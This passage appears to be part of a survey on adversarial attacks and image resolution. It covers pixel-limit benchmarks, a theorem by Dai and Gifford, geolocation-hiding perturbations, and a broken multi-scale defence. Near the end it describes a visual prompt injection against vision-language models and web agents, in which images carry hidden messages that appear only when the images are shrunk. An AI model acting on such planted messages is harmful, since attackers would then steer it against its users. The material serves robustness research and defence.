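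These effects are small. From 224 to 320 pixels, the number of values roughly doubles, but accuracy at 8 levels falls by only 2.5 percentage points. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found a far larger effect in a network that had no such training and was used to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The network takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so CIFAR images must be enlarged 12 times in each dimension.

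The score for this task is the chance that the detector ranks a random CIFAR-10 picture as more unfamiliar than a random CIFAR-100 picture, so guessing gives 50%. Without an attack, the score was 98%. An attack of 1 level lowered it to 93% when applied to the original thumbnail and to 41% when applied to the enlarged version. With a second scoring method, the same attacks lowered the score from 97% to 90% and 72%, respectively.

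The enlarged image has 144 times as many values as the thumbnail but no more information about the object. The attacker can use patterns up to 12 times finer than the thumbnail's pixels. These patterns are also harder to see when both images are shown at the same physical size, so the stronger attack may well be less visible. Fort used at most 128 attacked pictures and a simple 30-step attack, so the exact scores are rough, but these limitations can't explain the gap between 93% and 41%.

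The two studies together suggest that the effect of image size depends heavily on training. A network trained to resist attacks ignores much of the fine detail that an ordinary network responds to. When models are compared at different input sizes, one can therefore score better because it ignores fine patterns and another because it processes fewer pixels. The CIFAR result also shows that a benchmark must specify whether ε applies to the thumbnail or its enlargement, since both use the same number of levels.

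### What theory says about very large images

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit that applies to every classifier. Consider all possible images of n × n pixels with three colour values per pixel, and any class that contains at most half of them. More than 99% of the images in that class can be moved out of it by changing at most

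2 + 2.82 · n

colour values. That is 92 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image, or 3%. At 224 pixels it is 633 of 150,528, or 0.4%, and at 2,048 pixels it is less than 0.05%. The number of changes grows with the width of the image, while the number of values grows with the area.

The proof treats each image as a point linked to every image that differs from it in one value. Any set containing at most half of the points has a boundary so large that almost all of its members lie within a few steps of the outside. Dai and Gifford also construct a classifier that comes close to this limit. It sums all the values in the image and checks whether the total is above or below half the maximum. The limit on the number of changes can therefore be tightened by at most a constant factor.

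The theorem has little bearing on ordinary tests. It counts how many values change and lets each one change by any amount. The corresponding bound for the L-infinity norm is the full scale of 255 levels, so the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that is robust at ε = 8. Nearly all possible images also look like random static, and photographs may lie much further from the boundary than most images in their class.

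People are subject to the same limit. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who labels every image that appears on a monitor and leaves static unlabelled. If at least half of all possible images go unlabelled, changing a few hundred values is enough to move most labelled 224-pixel images out of the labelled set. Those changes may be plainly visible, so a change can be small by a norm, and become relatively smaller as images grow, without looking small to a viewer.

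### Two attacks on the same street scenes

*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) directly compares two attacks with the same ε on large pictures. The paper's own program edits photographs so that AI models can't work out where they were taken. It is compared with two older methods, MM-PGD and GeoShield, which alter pixels for the same purpose. Both older methods had a limit of 8 levels and worked on street scenes at their full size of 2048 × 1024 pixels. The table shows averages for 100 pictures, with root-mean-square changes estimated from the reported PSNR values.

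| Method | Largest change (levels) | Pixels changed | Root-mean-square change (levels) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-PGD | 8.9 | 61.3% | 1.4 | 0.035 |
| GeoShield | 7.9 | 99.3% | 5.0 | 0.273 |

GeoShield's LPIPS distance was 7.7 times that of MM-PGD, although its largest pixel change was slightly smaller. Jin and colleagues conclude that the L-infinity limit is a poor proxy for perceptual distortion, and attribute the gap to the number of pixels each method changed. But GeoShield changed only 1.6 times as many pixels as MM-PGD. The root-mean-square change among altered pixels was about 5.0 levels for GeoShield and 1.7 for MM-PGD, so the size of the typical change probably matters more than the number of pixels changed.

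These figures show how differently two attacks can use the same ball. Nobody rated how visible the changes were, so we can't conclude that GeoShield's were 7.7 times as visible. LPIPS also processes a fixed number of pixels at a time, so its value can change with image size. Jin and colleagues computed it at full size, but someone viewing the whole scene on a phone would see a much smaller version, with some of the fine changes averaged away.

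The larger distance gave only a little more protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro located 40.2% of 500 unmodified street scenes to within 500 metres. MM-PGD reduced this to 30.4% and GeoShield to 25.2%. Replacing a random 10% of pixels with values from a blurred copy reduced it to 28.0%. With GPT-5.2, the random method protected better than either attack. It reduced the rate from 11.4% to 4.0%, while MM-PGD reduced it to 8.8% and GeoShield to 6.4%.

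Both attacks were designed against other networks, so these results are not worst cases for the models tested on locating the pictures. The random method also changed some values by far more than 8 levels. Still, the comparison suggests that changes made without using a model's gradients can hide small clues in large pictures, such as distant signs, from the model.

### A defence that reads several scales

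If resizing removes fine noise, a classifier that reads an image at several sizes at once might resist attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built a defence on this idea in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They shrink each 32-pixel CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarge all the versions to the same size and stack them as a single input. They also shift each version by a few pixels and randomly vary its noise, contrast and colour. Human vision inspired the design, since small eye movements constantly shift the image on the retina and larger ones vary how sharply the retina registers an object.

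Averaging reduces the standard deviation of independent ±8-level noise from 8 at full size to 4 at 16 pixels, 2 at 8 pixels and 1 at 4 pixels. An attacker therefore needs coarse changes to alter all four versions, and coarse changes are more likely to look like part of an object. Attacks on the defended network produced changes that people could interpret, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model with this property will typically be robust.

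The defence also draws on the network's intermediate layers. When an attack changes the final layer's output from "dog" to "car", earlier layers often still give "dog" the highest score. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores so that no single layer can dominate. The best version used three such networks and scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8 levels, without adversarial training. The best figures for other methods at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%. Using several image sizes alone gave 41% and 25%, so it accounted for only part of the result.

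Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then trained the defence with its released code and designed an attack specifically for it. Their versions scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The new attack, with the same limit of 8 levels, reduced these scores to about 11% and 14%.

The defence had mainly made the attack's search difficult. Its random changes and the CrossMax rule produced a jagged error surface, on which a small step in a promising direction often led nowhere. Zhang and colleagues got round this in stages on CIFAR-10:

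| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Ordinary step-by-step attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over many random versions | 27.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different measure of error | 11.3% |

Each figure comes from 100 images, so it is uncertain by several points, but the overall drop is far larger. Zhang and colleagues tested neither the three-network version behind the 72% figure nor the versions with adversarial training, because nobody had released those models. The same search problem could affect them.

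Their first attempt ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured each one's limit from the previous attack's output, so the total change could far exceed 8 levels. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. AdvJND has a similar flaw because it recomputes its threshold map at every step.

The re-evaluation also weakens the case for the proposed link between robustness and perturbations that people can interpret. Some successful perturbations looked like the wrong class, such as dog features on a cat, but others had no visible meaning. Anyone setting a perceptual budget therefore cannot assume that a model's multi-scale design will force attackers to make changes people would recognise.

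In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) test a related defence that imitates the loss of detail in peripheral vision. They blur each training image and reduce its colour more strongly the farther a region is from a chosen point of gaze. They also simulate different viewing distances by changing how much of the image stays sharp. Their networks were 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate on altered images than ordinary networks, but less robust to attacks than adversarially trained networks. Matching some limits of human vision can therefore help a classifier, even if it still responds to some changes that people cannot see.

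### Vision-language models and native resolution

These questions matter more for models that take images at or near full size, but many robustness tests for vision-language models still use small inputs and a fixed cap on how much each pixel value can change. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits changes to 2 levels. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) trains with changes of up to 4 levels and compares image encoders with inputs 224 or 336 pixels wide. Neither cap accounts for how large the image looks to a viewer.

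Resizing an image can change a model's answers even without an attacker. *Res-Bench* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this and noted that researchers had barely compared ways of handling large images. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reduced test images to as little as 64 × 64 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL, which adapts to the size of the image, lost the most accuracy, with one score falling to 8.68%. A Llama model that converts every image to a fixed size declined more gradually. A robustness test therefore needs to measure accuracy without an attack at each image size, or it will count errors from lost detail as successful attacks.

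An attacker can also exploit the difference between sizes. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tested 300 pictures designed to reveal a hidden message only when shrunk. An attack succeeded if a model missed the message at the original 512 × 512 pixels but reported it from the smaller version. Across four models, the success rate averaged about 59% when the pictures were shrunk to 64 pixels and 18% at 128 pixels. At 224 and 336 pixels, every model's rate was below 11%.

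An attacked high-resolution image can pass a test at full size and still mislead a model that reads a small preview. The tester has to test the attack at every size the model might receive, while judging visibility at the size and distance at which a person would view the original.
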